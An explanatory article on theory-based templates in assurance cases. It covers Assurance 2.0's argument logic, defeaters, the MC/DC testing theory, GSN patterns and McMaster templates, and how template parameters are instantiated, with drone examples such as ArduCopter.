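# Theory-Based Templates in Assurance Cases: Instantiation, Preconditions and Automated Checking

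## Assurance cases and the role of theories in them

An assurance case is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system has a stated critical property in a stated environment. The property is usually safety, in which case the argument is called a safety case, but it can also be security or reliability. The developers of a system, such as flight control software or the protection system of a nuclear reactor, write the case, and assessors review it before recommending for or against putting the system into service. A theory-based template is a reusable part of such an argument, with parameters that a user replaces with the particulars of one system. Each template belongs to a theory, which here means a self-contained, separately reviewed account of why a method or design justifies a certain kind of claim. Robin Bloomfield, of the safety consultancy Adelard and City, University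 of London, and John Rushby, of the research institute SRI International, developed this form of the idea as part of Assurance 2.0, their approach to assurance cases.

An older practice relies on standards, which list what developers must produce. DO-178C, the guidance for software in civil aircraft, sets 71 objectives. Bloomfield and Rushby (2022), in *Assessing Confidence with Assurance 2.0*, liken these objectives to claims that evidence must support. Most of the reasoning behind them is unstated. In *Explicate ’78*, Holloway and Graydon (2018) reconstructed for the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) the argument implicit in DO-178C, and found its warrants, the reasons that connect evidence with conclusion, hard to discern. Developers who write an assurance case have to write those reasons down. *Understanding and Evaluating Assurance Cases* treats this explicit argument as the main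 thing assurance cases add to standards.

### A small example

Holloway (2020), in *Understanding Assurance Cases*, a course that he first gave to FAA and NASA staff in 2015 and 2016, teaches the subject with the help of a household example. As Bloomfield and Rushby retell it, a teenager called Jon asks his father whether his friend Tim may drive him to a game. The father wants an assurance case for the claim that Tim is a safe driver. The case he gets rests on four statements:

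- Tim meets every legal requirement for driving.
- Tim has never had an accident.
- People who know Tim regard him as a safe driver.
- Nothing in Tim's life at the moment is likely to make him drive worse than usual.

Each of these is a claim, a statement about the system or its environment that is either true or false and that the case must support. "Tim is a safe driver" is the top claim, and the four statements are its subclaims. The inference from the subclaims to their parent claim is an argument step, and it has a written justification explaining why the parent claim follows. Evidence supports the lowest-level claims. Tim's licence might support the claim about legal requirements, and a letter from his insurer might support the claim about accidents. The letter, the claim it supports and the step between them make up a subcase, the part of the case that supports one claim.

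Goal Structuring Notation (GSN) is a common way of drawing assurance arguments as diagrams. Its users call a claim a "goal", an argument step a "strategy" and evidence a "solution". Holloway and Graydon prefer the older terms "conclusion", "warrant" and "premise", which come from logic and philosophy.

Jon's father could accept all four subclaims and still wonder whether four are enough. The argument addresses this with a side-claim, an extra claim that, if true, ensures that the subclaims entail the parent claim. Here it would be something like "these four properties cover everything that matters to whether a young man drives safely". In an engineering case, the side-claim might be that the analysis has found every hazard. An argument that takes the hazards one at a time can show that the system is safe only if that side-claim is true.

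The father may also raise more specific objections. If Tim passed his test only last week, for example, his clean record covers just seven days and is very little evidence. A recorded doubt or counter-claim like this is called a defeater. In *Assurance 2.0*, the manifesto for their approach, Bloomfield and Rushby (2020) use a distinction from philosophy to sort defeaters into two kinds. An undercutting defeater challenges the support for a claim, as this one does. A rebutting defeater contradicts the claim itself, as a police report of a crash would. Whoever raises a defeater attaches it to the point in doubt, and the developers investigate. If they refute it, they keep the refutation on file for later readers with the same worry. If the objection is right, they amend the case, perhaps by adding a fifth subclaim about experience, or accept what remains as a residual risk.

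### The logic of an argument step

Write C for the parent claim, S₁ to S₄ for the subclaims and W for the side-claim. Bloomfield and Rushby give the step the form

W ⊃ ((S₁ ∧ S₂ ∧ S₃ ∧ S₄) ⊃ C)

where ⊃ stands for "implies" and ∧ for "and". This is equivalent to

(W ∧ S₁ ∧ S₂ ∧ S₃ ∧ S₄) ⊃ C

because both formulas are false in exactly one situation, when W and all four subclaims are true and C is false. As far as logic goes, then, the side-claim is simply one more premise. Authors keep it apart so that the question of sufficiency has a place of its own, with its own evidence.

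A step of this form is deductive, meaning that if everything on the left is true, the parent claim must be true. Many assurance cases instead use inductive steps, in which the subclaims support the parent claim without guaranteeing it. Bloomfield and Rushby object that every inductive step hides an unstated doubt. If the subclaims only suggest C, some missing claim M must be needed to complete the inference, and they want M shown in the diagram, even as an unsupported placeholder reading "something missing here". They accept inductive steps early in development, but afterwards only where a deductive step proves impossible.

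Not everyone accepts this reading. The philosopher Trudy Govier introduced its name, Natural Language Deductivism, as a pejorative, to stress that everyday informal arguments do not work like proofs. Holloway's *The Friendly Argument Notation (FAN)* (2023) lets an author write "is required by" when true premises are supposed to guarantee the conclusion and "is justified by" when they need not. Bloomfield and Rushby (2024), in *Confidence in Assurance 2.0 Cases*, reply that an assurance case differs from a debate because a gap in its reasoning may hide a safety flaw. They also require premises to be only reasonable or plausible, in which case the conclusion is reasonable or plausible too. So nobody has to be certain that Tim's four properties cover everything. The deductive form puts that uncertainty into W, where the father can look for it.

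The finished argument is valid if its steps fit together logically, whatever its claims mean. Because the steps are so simple, validity can be checked from the argument's structure alone. The argument must form a connected graph with a single top claim, its branches must end in evidence or explicitly marked assumptions, and a step that needs a particular subclaim must receive exactly that subclaim from the branch below. The argument is sound if it is valid and people accept its premises and justifications as true.

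Tim's case could be valid even if the licence it relies on were forged. A subtler fault is possible if the insurer knows only of accidents that led to a claim for damages. The branch then establishes that Tim has had no *reported* accident, although the box in the diagram is labelled "no accident". By Bloomfield and Rushby's definitions, the argument is still valid because the boxes connect properly, but it is unsound because the justification supports only the weaker claim. Software can check the connections, but judging the justifications takes a person. Bloomfield and Rushby require the justifications to be indefeasible, meaning that the developers have considered doubts so thoroughly that no credible doubt remains that could change the decision.

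### Five kinds of step

Assurance 2.0 also limits each step to one of five forms, called building blocks. Bloomfield and Rushby argue that this spares authors a "bewilderment of choice".

- A concretion step replaces a general claim with a more precise one, as when "the system is correct" becomes "the system satisfies its high-level requirements".
- A substitution step infers that one description of the system has a certain property from the fact that another description, or the same one, has a related property.
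- A decomposition step divides a claim over an explicit list, for instance of components, hazards or periods of time.
- A calculation step derives a value in the parent claim, usually a number, from values in the subclaims by means of a formula.
- An evidence incorporation step connects an item of evidence with a claim about what that evidence directly shows.

Each kind can have a side-claim suited to it. In strict Assurance 2.0 form, the single step in the argument about Tim becomes two. A substitution leads from "Tim has all four properties" to "Tim is a safe driver", and a decomposition below it splits the first claim into four, one for each property.

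Evidence usually needs two steps as well. Suppose that engineers have tested a program to MC/DC coverage, a demanding criterion under which the tests must show that each condition in a decision can independently affect the outcome. An evidence incorporation step supports the measured claim that the tests took place and reached this coverage. A substitution step then connects this to a useful claim that the developers want to establish, for example that the program contains no unreachable code. The test results alone don't justify this second step. The justification has to come from a general account of how to perform MC/DC testing, why it works and which claims it can support.

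### Why the justification moves into a theory

The same need arises with Tim, where almost everything depends on the side-claim, which must justify using these four properties and no others. Holloway's layout puts this justification in the argument itself. He chose the layout to illustrate how cases work, without recommending it, and Bloomfield and Rushby use it to show what goes wrong. A proper justification would need historical data on young male drivers, accident statistics and a discussion of risk factors, and in full detail this material would swamp the argument. Somebody also has to write and judge it, and the people writing Tim's case would need to be experts on the driving habits of young men, the safety of his car and the hazards of the route. Other cases might require knowledge of radiation therapy or of the explosive bolts in a spacecraft.

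Their remedy is a separate theory of driving safety by young men, which specialists write and evaluate and which the case cites. The theory justifies the substitution step by explaining why a set of observable or measurable properties ensures that a young man drives safely. It might well settle on the same four properties that Holloway chose, but the people writing the case would no longer argue that the four suffice. They would instead use side-claims to argue that the theory is credible, on grounds such as who wrote it, who reviewed it and where others have used it before, and that it applies to Tim. Whether it applies still takes some thought, because even a good theory based on data about daylight driving would not cover the drive home from a game that ends at eleven at night.

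Bloomfield and Rushby also allow the four topics to be treated as hazards that young drivers pose, identified by a hazard analysis and supplied to the argument as evidence. The principle changes little, since the details of the hazard analysis also stay outside the argument.

An assurance case can easily end up containing an unplanned theory. Bloomfield and Rushby give the example of a claim that a test process is sound, supported by three subclaims: the test oracle (the means of judging whether an outcome is correct) is sound, the procedure is sound, and the software under test is the actual software. To make the step deductive, the author adds a side-claim that nothing else threatens the soundness of the tests. The author has now started an ad hoc theory of sound testing in the middle of a case about something else. Bloomfield and Rushby recommend writing the theory separately so that it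 can be properly reviewed and used in other cases. They expect that a review would find more than three threats.

Hawkins, Kelly and colleagues keep such material out of the main argument in a different way. They divide a safety case into a safety argument and a confidence argument, and link each part of the safety argument to the reasons for trusting it. This makes the safety argument easier to read. But a confidence argument is about one safety argument, whereas engineers can reuse a theory of MC/DC testing for every program they test that way.

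Much of the benefit of a separate theory depends on reuse. In a single case, it makes the diagram tidier and lets specialists do the specialist work, but someone must still write and check the theory. The work decreases when many cases use the same theory and its assessment becomes generally accepted. Bloomfield and Rushby call such a theory pre-certified. Later users must show that it suits their system and that they have applied it properly, but they generally don't need to re-examine its internal argument. If the theory comes with a template, they also have a generic subcase to start from. In *Assurance 2.0 in a Nutshell*, Bloomfield and Rushby (2024) say that standards bodies should deliver theories instead of guidelines, which would publish the kind of reasoning that Holloway and Graydon had to reconstruct from DO-178C.

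### Origins

In the 1970s, the structured safety case first required developers to argue explicitly how a system's design and the checks and tests on it combine to ensure safety. In the 1990s, these arguments began to be structured as claims and evidence, and two notations for them appeared. GSN grew out of work at the University of York, and Claims, Arguments, Evidence (CAE) came from Adelard. Assurance 2.0 builds on CAE. GSN patterns followed in the late 1990s. A pattern is a reusable argument structure with gaps for the details of a system, and it need not carry its own justification. GSN is still under development, and its third version is the *GSN Community Standard* (2021) from the Safety-Critical Systems Club (SCSC).

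During the 2010s, researchers wrote assurance case templates on a larger scale, some designed to match a whole standard, such as ISO 26262 for road vehicles. Software tools for patterns also appeared. Denney (2022), in *Tool Support for Assurance Case Development*, describes AdvoCATE, a NASA tool that can fill in patterns automatically. He and his colleagues have used it in safety work on unmanned aircraft.

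Bloomfield and Rushby's 2020 manifesto also advised developing theories separately from the cases that use them. Their later work on templates was part of Clarissa, a project led by Honeywell with Adelard, SRI and the University of Texas at Dallas as partners. The US defence research agency DARPA and the Air Force Research Laboratory funded it. According to NCC Group's *Consistent Logical Automated Reasoning for Integrated System Software Assurance (CLARISSA)* (2024), the project belonged to Technical Area 3 of ARCOS, a DARPA programme to speed up software certification. The team built its prototype tools on ASCE, Adelard's existing software for assurance cases.

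## What a theory-based template contains

Software can help to build a case from theories only if the theories have a regular structure, which the Clarissa team gave them. *Enabling Theory-based Continuous Assurance*, a 2024 workshop paper by Varadarajan, Bloomfield and colleagues, shows this structure as a tree of claims, argument steps and evidence beneath a generic claim. When a case contains a claim of the same kind, the same tree goes beneath it, with the details of the specific system filled in.

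Not every theory has a template, but Bloomfield and Rushby expect any template to emerge from the theory. Two teams could cite the same theory in subcases with quite different structures. A theory with a template supplies six kinds of material. The examples below come from a theory of static analysis (examining code without running it). Varadarajan, Bloomfield and colleagues applied this theory to the drone autopilot ArduCopter in *CLARISSA*, their 2023 overview of the project.

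- The generic top claim states what the theory can establish. Here it is that tool T guarantees, by static analysis of code C, that component S satisfies property P in environment E.
- The parameters are the placeholders T, C, S, P and E, along with one for the type of code (source or binary). They can recur anywhere in the template, and the user replaces them throughout.
- The argument steps lead from the evidence up to the top claim. They take the same five forms as in any Assurance 2.0 case, and each has a justification that cites the relevant part of the theory.
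- The side-claims cover such matters as whether the theory suits this kind of system. Some of them can serve as preconditions, which the user must establish before applying the template at all.
- The evidence obligations describe what the user must supply. The theory's authors have never seen the user's program, so they can only specify the kind of analysis report that has to go in each place.
- The standing defeaters are doubts that experts already associate with the method. The authors attach them to the claims or steps concerned. Anyone who applies the template must refute or accept each one, as with any other defeater.

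In an ordinary assurance case, the defeaters depend on who reviews it. A template's standing defeaters record concerns that earlier users raised, so a team new to static analysis does not have to think of them all itself.

### The theory of MC/DC testing

Bloomfield and Rushby's usual example of a theory is the one behind MC/DC testing. Programs make choices through decisions, such as "if the aircraft is on the ground and the crew has pulled the lever, open the door", which combines two conditions. Condition/decision coverage, a weaker criterion than MC/DC, requires only that each condition and the whole decision be true at least once and false at least once. Two tests satisfy it here, one with both conditions true and one with both false.

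If the programmer had typed "or" instead of "and", however, the faulty program would still pass both tests. For each condition, MC/DC in its basic form requires two tests that differ only in that condition and produce different outcomes. The door decision then needs three tests: one with both conditions true, one with only the first true, and one with only the second true. The faulty program fails the last two because it opens a door that should stay shut.

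In Varadarajan and colleagues' diagram of the theory, the evidence obligations fall into two groups. The first supports the precondition that the requirements-based tests are complete. It consists of tests at several levels, from small units of code to the software running on its hardware, and an analysis of how well the tests cover the requirements. The second group supports the claim that the structural coverage analysis is complete. It consists of reports on statement, condition and decision coverage, up to MC/DC.

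The measured claim is that the code has "excellent" MC/DC coverage. A substitution step leads from this to the useful claim that the code contains no unintended function. The step has a side-claim labelled "equivalence justification", and the diagram includes a defeater labelled "potential issues".

The reasoning behind the step depends on engineers writing the tests from the requirements, without looking at the code, and then recording which parts of the code the tests exercise. If a branch never runs, either the tests have missed a requirement or no requirement calls for that branch. The precondition rules out the first possibility. The branch may then be a forgotten debugging command, or something a programmer added deliberately without telling anyone. Once coverage is complete, no such branch remains. Without the precondition the argument fails, because engineers could reach full coverage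 by reading the code and writing tests to fit it, and those tests would exercise the debugging command too.

### Whether coverage supports the useful claim

The useful claim is "no unintended function" in the diagram, but elsewhere in the same paper, and in Bloomfield and Rushby's short summary of their approach, it is that there is no unreachable code. These are different claims, and coverage supports the second much better than the first.

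Unreachable code is code that no input can cause to run. If a test has run a piece of code, something can reach it, so the inference is almost deductive. A gap remains because low-level tests often call one function directly, so a function could have full coverage from its own tests even if nothing in the finished program calls it. A side-claim that the coverage comes from tests of the integrated program would close this gap.

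"No unintended function" is a stronger claim, and it does not follow from coverage. For example, the branch that opens the aircraft door might also erase the fault log, an action no requirement mentions. The three tests run this branch and the door behaves correctly, but they miss the erasure because nobody designed them to check the log. The program then has an unintended function despite full coverage. To make the step deductive, the side-claim would have to exclude such cases, perhaps supported by a review that traces every line of code back to a requirement. The diagram's evidence obligations include no such review.

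Bloomfield and Rushby have a way of measuring the problem. They recommend weighing evidence E for a useful claim C with confirmation measures, one of which they credit to the wartime codebreaking of Good and Turing:

Good(C, E) = log [ P(E | C) / P(E | ¬C) ]

The measure compares how probable the evidence would be if the claim were true with how probable it would be if the claim were false. Let the claim C be "no unintended function" and the evidence E be complete coverage. If an unintended function has its own branch, requirements-based tests will probably miss that branch. Complete coverage would then be unlikely, so the measure is high and E is strong evidence against such a function. If the function shares a branch with something the program needs, as in the door example, complete coverage is just as likely with the function as without it. The ratio of the two probabilities is then 1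 and its logarithm is 0, so E is no evidence against the function.

Bloomfield and Rushby also discuss a simpler case of evidence that supports only part of a claim. Learning that a card is an ace makes it more likely to be the ace of hearts, which is red, but it could still be the ace of clubs. When a claim combines several statements, they require the evidence to establish every one. "No unintended function" combines two statements, that there is nothing extra in code the tests missed and that there is nothing extra in code they ran, and coverage establishes only the first.

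Sometimes the remedy is to reword a claim. In the Second World War, the US Army Air Force wanted to know where to add armour to its planes. Those that returned had 1.73 bullet holes per square foot in the fuselage and 1.11 in the engines. Because these planes had survived, the holes were in places where a plane could be hit and still get home, so the statistician Abraham Wald advised putting armour where there were no holes. As Bloomfield and Rushby tell the story, the mistake in armouring the fuselage would be to measure damage and draw a conclusion about survival. In the MC/DC theory, one could similarly narrow the useful claim to "the code has no branch that the requirements-based tests leave unexercised".

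The diagram is only a sketch, and a complete theory would have to specify what the "equivalence justification" contains. The sketch does include a place for it, so the gap is easy to find.

### Subroutines and macros

Bloomfield and Rushby use a programming analogy to distinguish their templates from those in other assurance tools. A macro is text that software copies into a program wherever the macro's name occurs, and the copy is then ordinary code. A subroutine is separate code that programmers write once and call by name. In their view, others treat a template as a macro, a part of a diagram that an author pastes into a case and must then justify along with everything else. Bloomfield and Rushby's own templates resemble subroutines because they contain the full argument, including the narrative justifications and the theory behind them.

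Suppose that ten projects use MC/DC testing. If they share a macro, all ten cases have the same boxes, but each team must still explain why coverage supports the useful claim. With a shared subroutine, that explanation is written once, in the theory. The fault-log problem would then affect all ten cases, but correcting the theory would also correct the reasoning for all ten.

Even with a good template, some work has to be repeated for each use. In an example from *Assurance Case Development for Evolving Software Product Lines* (2025), a developer applies three formal templates, one of them for model checking, in which software checks exhaustively whether a model of a system satisfies a property. The developer still has to justify the specification of a query, the formulas that express the properties, the query engine and the model checker. The support for the engine and the model checker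 needs to be produced only once, but the query specification and the formulas are specific to each use and have to be justified each time.

Bloomfield and Rushby later relaxed the comparison. Their October 2024 summary allows users either to expand a template in place, like a macro, or to refer to it, like a subroutine. Their paper on confidence adds that assessors examine an expanded subcase as part of the main argument, whereas a separate subcase functions as a lemma, a result proved separately that others can cite. Here "macro" and "subroutine" describe where the boxes appear, but the original contrast was mainly about where the justification comes from. A template can keep its justifications in either layout, provided the tool copies them along with the boxes.

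The layout still has practical effects. Expansion lets a reviewer attach a defeater to an individual box and lets an author adapt the argument to an unusual system. But the adapted copy may differ from the argument that the theory's reviewers accepted, and a later correction to the theory won't change the copy unless someone updates it.

### GSN patterns and McMaster templates

GSN patterns also have placeholders and can leave much open. An author can make a branch optional, allow it to repeat, or require at least two of five lines of argument. The author can also ask for "quantitative evidence" without specifying the kind of analysis. *Automatic Instantiation of Assurance Cases from Patterns Using Large Language Models* (2024) describes patterns as templates that people form from repeated structures and earlier successful cases. The main reason to trust a pattern is therefore that its argument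 has worked before, which may mean only that an assessor accepted it, whereas a theory has to explain why the argument works.

The SCSC Assurance Case Working Group's *Goal Structuring Notation Community Standard* (2021) requires each pattern to have a written description as well as a diagram, and lists twelve topics for the description. "Applicability" covers the circumstances in which the pattern is suitable, much as preconditions do. "Consequences" covers the support that the user still has to provide, and "implementation" includes known pitfalls, which a theory might record as standing defeaters. None of the twelve is specifically about why the subclaims are sufficient for the parent claim. An author could explain this in the description or in GSN's justification symbol, but the list does not require it.

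Version 3 of the standard also introduced "template" as a technical term with a narrower meaning. A GSN template is a pattern that needs no further development, together with the data to fill it in. In one example, a table lists the ways an engine's fuel control software can contribute to hazards in the larger system, three for fuel starvation and two for fuel exhaustion. The reader gets one diagram and a table instead of five almost identical branches. *Goal Structuring Notation Standard* (2021), the SCSC Assurance Case Working Group's slides about the new version, states that templates are meant to avoid graphical repetition. Ideally, according to the slides, tools would show either the template with its table or the fully expanded argument. This is close to Bloomfield and Rushby's choice between reference and expansion, but a GSN template need not include a theory.

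Wassyng, Joannou and colleagues at McMaster University in Canada use the word "template" for something much larger. *New Standards for Trustworthy Cyber-Physical Systems* proposes templates that are complete assurance cases for a class of products, such as infusion pumps. Experts would write the template before anyone develops the individual products, and it could serve as a standard for them. To see what the template must allow for, the researchers compare the cases for two similar products. The evidence always differs, and some branches belong to only one of the products.

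Wassyng's (2015) talk on an early form of the idea, *A Template for an Assurance Case Shall Be Known as an Assurance Case Template*, illustrated such branches with insulin pumps. Some pumps have a light for use in the dark, so the branch about the light is optional. A pump has either a standard Luer connector for its tubing or some other connector, so exactly one of the two connector branches applies. Glucose readings may come from a meter, from manual entry or from both, so at least one of the branches for these two sources applies.

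Each evidence box in a McMaster template describes the required evidence and lists its acceptance criteria, the conditions the evidence must meet to be sufficient. Developers then know in advance how assessors will judge their product, and different assessors are more likely to agree. The MC/DC diagram would benefit from such criteria because "excellent" coverage is vague. A criterion could instead require full coverage, measured on the executable code, with no failed tests.

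The McMaster group also wants the reasoning written out. Wassyng complained in the talk that many cases contain only a phrase such as "argue over mitigation of hazards". By that standard, he said, a proof that there are infinitely many prime numbers could read "argue over the product of known primes + 1".

| Form | Scope | Justification | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Assurance 2.0 template | One method or design | Comes with the theory | Obligations for the user to meet |
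| GSN pattern | Any reusable part of an argument | Optional | May remain undeveloped |
| GSN version 3 template | An argument that repeats with different data | Optional | Needs no further development, only data |
| McMaster template | A whole case for a class of products | Explicit reasoning in the template | Description and acceptance criteria |

Wassyng and colleagues worried that developers using the McMaster approach would fill in the blanks without thinking, and they expected any template to have omissions. They did not yet know how to write a template for a system that combines other existing systems. Only preliminary results, from infusion pumps, suggested that one structure can fit a whole class of products.

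### The case for looser forms

A pattern is useful before anyone knows enough to write a theory. Engineers working with a new technology may have a sensible way to organise the argument but no settled account of why their methods work. They can reuse the structure and justify each case separately until they know more. Wassyng and colleagues similarly advise against waiting for researchers to agree on the right form of reasoning. They would like arguments to be formal eventually, but they think almost any explicit reasoning would improve on current practice.

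There is also a limit to how much doubt a template can remove in advance. The SCSC Assurance Case Working Group gives the example of inferring that a driver travelling at 80 mph is breaking the speed limit, which fails if the road is private. Someone can always imagine another such exception, and the working group advises reviewers to use judgement and not to chase "an unattainable deductive argument". Bloomfield and Rushby would answer that the argument should include a side-claim that the road is public, but an author can write side-claims only for exceptions that somebody has thought of.

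Having to justify a pasted diagram anew can even be an advantage, because an engineer who knows the door software might remember that it writes to the fault log. The author of a general theory of MC/DC testing would have no reason to think of that.

These are good reasons to use patterns where no mature theory exists. They are weaker for an established method that many projects use in much the same way. With only a pattern, each team would have to discover the fault-log problem for itself, and some would miss it.

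### Three tasks for tools

Bloomfield and Rushby name three ways software could use a theory's template. It could check a subcase built by hand, construct a subcase by filling in the template under human direction, or search for theories and templates that apply and fill them in to synthesise parts of a case automatically. By 2024, the Clarissa tools had prototype support for synthesis, which users could also restrict to construct a particular subcase. Varadarajan and colleagues had already described a form of checking, in which a logic program tests whether the objects, properties and environments in a subcase match the theory's definition.

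## Filling in a template for a specific claim

Checking, constructing and synthesising a subcase all depend on instantiation, the replacement of a template's parameters with specific items. In Bloomfield and Rushby's example, a template for requirements written in Honeywell's CLEAR notation has the top claim "requirements for x are correct". To support the claim "requirements for ArduCopter AFS are correct", the user replaces x with "ArduCopter AFS" throughout the template. AFS, from the DesCert project, is a safety monitor for the ArduCopter drone. *DesCert* (Shankar, Bhatt and colleagues, 2022) describes the project as a formal, tool-based way to develop new software together with the evidence for it.

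With one parameter, this is little more than search and replace. The theory of static analysis has six parameters, and the work then falls into five steps:

1. Match the specific claim to the template's generic top claim.
2. Bind each parameter, which means choosing the item that will replace it.
3. Carry the binding through every claim, side-claim, justification, evidence obligation and defeater in the template.
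4. Attach the evidence that the obligations call for.
5. List whatever still lacks support.

### Objects, properties and environments

The first step is hard to automate if claims exist only as English sentences. An engineer can tell that "the code has no unreachable parts" and "every part of the code is reachable" make the same claim, but the two sentences share few words. Murugesan, Wong and colleagues (2024), in *Automating Semantic Analysis of System Assurance Cases using Goal-directed ASP*, therefore keep the English and record each claim in a second form beside it. This form names an object, a property, and the environment in which the object has the property. "ArduCopter software is fit for purpose in its intended environment" becomes

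claim([arducopter_software], [fit_for_purpose], [arducopterEnv])

The square brackets are there because a claim can have several objects and several properties, in which case the author must also record how they go together. With objects X and Y and properties P and Q, there are three possibilities:

- Each property relates all the objects to one another, giving P(X,Y) and Q(X,Y). "Consistent" works like this when two requirements documents are consistent with each other.
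- Each property belongs to each object separately, giving P(X), P(Y), Q(X) and Q(Y).
- Each property belongs to one particular object, giving P(X) and Q(Y). The high-level requirements might be traceable to the design, for instance, and the low-level requirements to the test cases.

In a theory, the objects and environments are variables, and each variable has a type, such as "tool" or "code". The properties are constants. A user can replace a variable of type "code" with any program, but cannot replace "has no unreachable code" with "has no unintended function". The property in the case must match the property in the theory exactly, because the theory's reasoning is about that property. As the MC/DC example showed, two properties that sound alike can need quite different support.

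Before applying a theory, the author declares the types and lists the system's items of each type. The author then chooses a theory and picks a value for each variable from the list for its type. Murugesan and colleagues identify this with substitution in logic, which replaces variables with terms.

Exact matching requires everyone to use the same vocabulary. If the theory's label is "no_unreachable_code" and the case's label is "all_code_reachable", the claims don't match even though they mean the same thing. Filling in three extra fields for every node is also tedious. Murugesan and colleagues have added language models that extract the fields from the English text, but in 2024 they described this support as limited.

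### Static analysis of ArduCopter

Varadarajan and colleagues used four theories in their ArduCopter assurance case. They used one of these, the theory of static analysis, in the part which argues that the software has no unacceptable effects. The claim it had to support was about the results of the Checker Framework, a static analysis tool. The table below gives values for the theory's six parameters. The first three values come from their paper, and the other three are illustrative.

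| Parameter | Kind of item | Value |
|---|---|---|
| T | Tool | Checker Framework |
| C | Code | ArduCopter |
| X | Type of code (source or binary) | Binary |
| S | Software component | Safety monitor |
| P | Property of the code | No null-pointer errors |
| E | Environment | ArduCopter's intended environment |

The top claim of the new subcase is then that the Checker Framework guarantees, by static analysis of the ArduCopter binary code for the safety monitor, that the code has no null-pointer errors in ArduCopter's intended environment. (A null-pointer error occurs when a program tries to use an item of data that isn't there.)

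The third step applies the same six values to the rest of the template. A subclaim of the form "T can analyse code of type X" becomes "the Checker Framework can analyse binary code", and an evidence obligation for "the report of T on C" becomes a request for the Checker Framework's report on ArduCopter. The ArduCopter team attached evidence everywhere the theory required it, but they also recorded defeaters throughout the case, most of them about inadequate justifications or claims that needed more evidence. The fifth step therefore also requires someone to judge whether each item of evidence is enough.

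In this theory, the property P is a parameter, but Murugesan and colleagues require properties to be constants. One solution is to treat P as an object, chosen from a list of things that static analysis can establish. The constant property is then the relation "guarantees by static analysis", which connects the tool, the code and P. Another solution is to write a separate theory for each value of P. This would take more work but might be safer, because a tool that reliably finds null-pointer errors may be useless for finding timing errors.

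### Why binding should be mechanical

The theory's definition uses T for the tool and X for the type of code. Varadarajan and colleagues swap the letters when they describe the binding in their text, setting "Tool X" to the Checker Framework and "Type T" to binary. Human readers can easily miss the swap because the words "tool" and "type" make the intention clear. A program that followed the letters would produce the claim that the tool "binary" guarantees something by static analysis of code of type "Checker Framework".

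The slip is harmless in a sentence of explanation, but it could do harm in a subcase that somebody fills in by hand, where the author has to make the same six replacements in node after node and may get one wrong. A reviewer would have to read every node to find the error. Nobody can make this mistake if the author chooses the tool once, from a list that contains only tools, and software makes the replacements.

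However, software will also copy a bad value into every node. The Checker Framework normally examines Java source code during compilation, so "binary" is a surprising value for X, though there may be a good explanation in this project. Both "source" and "binary" are legitimate types of code, so software would accept either, and only someone who knows the tool would question the choice.

### Patterns that repeat and branch

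The static-analysis subcase has the same structure whatever values are filled in. Other arguments change structure with the system, for example when they need one branch for each hazard. The fullest account of how to instantiate such arguments covers GSN patterns. Denney and Pai published the first version in *A Formal Basis for Safety Case Patterns* (2013), when tools could copy a pattern's diagram but users had to replace its abstract parts by hand. They extended it in a longer NASA report, *Safety Case Patterns* (2015).

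A parameter has the form {h :: hazard}, where h is a variable of type hazard. A node with a parameter is a data node, and a node without one is boilerplate. A link can have a range for how many times the part below it may occur, such as 1..5 for one to five times or 0..1 for an optional part. A choice between branches also has a range, for the number of branches the author may keep. A pattern can also contain a loop, which allows part of it to occur again beneath itself. This is useful when a hazard breaks down into lower-level hazards that need the same treatment.

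Four operations turn a pattern into an argument:

- Instantiating a parameter replaces the variable with a value of the right type.
- Resolving a choice keeps a permitted number of branches and removes the others.
- Resolving a repetition replaces the repeated part with separate copies, as many as the range allows.
- Unfolding a loop replaces the link that leads back up with a link down to a fresh copy of the looped part.

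Write P ⊑ A if some sequence of these operations leads from pattern P to A. In slightly simplified notation, Denney and Pai define the meaning of a pattern as the set of all finished arguments that one can reach from it:

P = { A | P ⊑ A, and A has no parameters, choices, repetitions or loops left }

A diagram is an instance of a pattern if it belongs to the set.

The order of the operations can affect the result. Suppose a pattern lets the author argue about each hazard either from its causes or from the measures against it, and a loop repeats this part for lower-level hazards. If the author chooses before unfolding the loop, the same choice applies at every level, whereas unfolding the loop first allows a separate choice at each level.

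Some diagrams that look like patterns have no sensible instances, so Denney and Pai add three restrictions:

- A repeated link must lead to a data node before any other repetition begins. The values then determine the number of copies, which for boilerplate alone would be arbitrary.
- Every loop must have a way out. It is not enough to check each loop separately, because a series of choices could lead from one loop to another for ever.
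- A node may have several parents in the pattern, but only one in any instance.

They also define when the resulting argument is well formed. It must have a goal (a claim) at the top and contain no cycles. Links may start only from goals and strategies (argument steps). A goal must not lead directly to another goal, so that every division of a claim is explained by a strategy. A strategy must not lead directly to another strategy or to evidence. Only goals and strategies may be marked "undeveloped", meaning that their support is still to come. People who write arguments often break some of these rules in practice, and AdvoCATE, the tool in which Denney and Pai implemented patterns, also accepts a relaxed version of the rules.

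### An example with three hazards

Denney and Pai's report includes a pattern for turning a hazard table into an argument. A simplified version has five nodes, each directly below the one before:

- Goal: all hazards of {s :: system} are under control.
- Strategy: argue over each hazard.
- Goal: hazard {h :: hazard} is under control. (This occurs one or more times.)
- Strategy: argue from the safety measure {m :: mitigation}. (This occurs one or more times for each hazard.)
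- Goal: requirement {r :: requirement} holds.

Let s be a survey drone, and let its engineers supply this table:

| Hazard h | Mitigation m | Requirement r |
|---|---|---|
| Flight outside the permitted area | Geofence monitor | R1: the drone turns back before it crosses the boundary |
| Loss of battery power | Low-battery landing | R2: the drone lands before its charge falls below 15% |
| Loss of the radio link | Automatic return | R3: the drone starts for home within five seconds |

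Software can now create a node for each value and add the boilerplate that connects it with the node above. The result is this argument:

- All hazards of the survey drone are under control.
  - Argue over each hazard.
    - Flight outside the permitted area is under control.
      - Argue from the geofence monitor.
        - R1 holds.
    - Loss of battery power is under control.
      - Argue from the low-battery landing.
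        - R2 holds.
    - Loss of the radio link is under control.
      - Argue from the automatic return.
        - R3 holds.

The pattern's five nodes have become eleven. The strategy "argue over each hazard" occurs only once because it is above the point where the repetition starts. If the engineers later add a spare battery as a second measure against loss of power, with a requirement R4, the new row needs a label showing where to attach it, which Denney and Pai call a join point. Here the join point would consist of the hazard node and the value "loss of battery power". The new row would bring the total to thirteen nodes.

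Their report sketches a proof that this procedure works if the pattern obeys the three restrictions and the table complies with the pattern. A table complies if its values have the right types, the number of values falls within each range, and no value occurs without a value for a node above it. The procedure then produces a full instance of the pattern if the table also supplies everything the pattern needs lower down, and otherwise produces only the upper part of one. The earlier 2013 paper had stated, without proof, that any compliant table gives a full instance.

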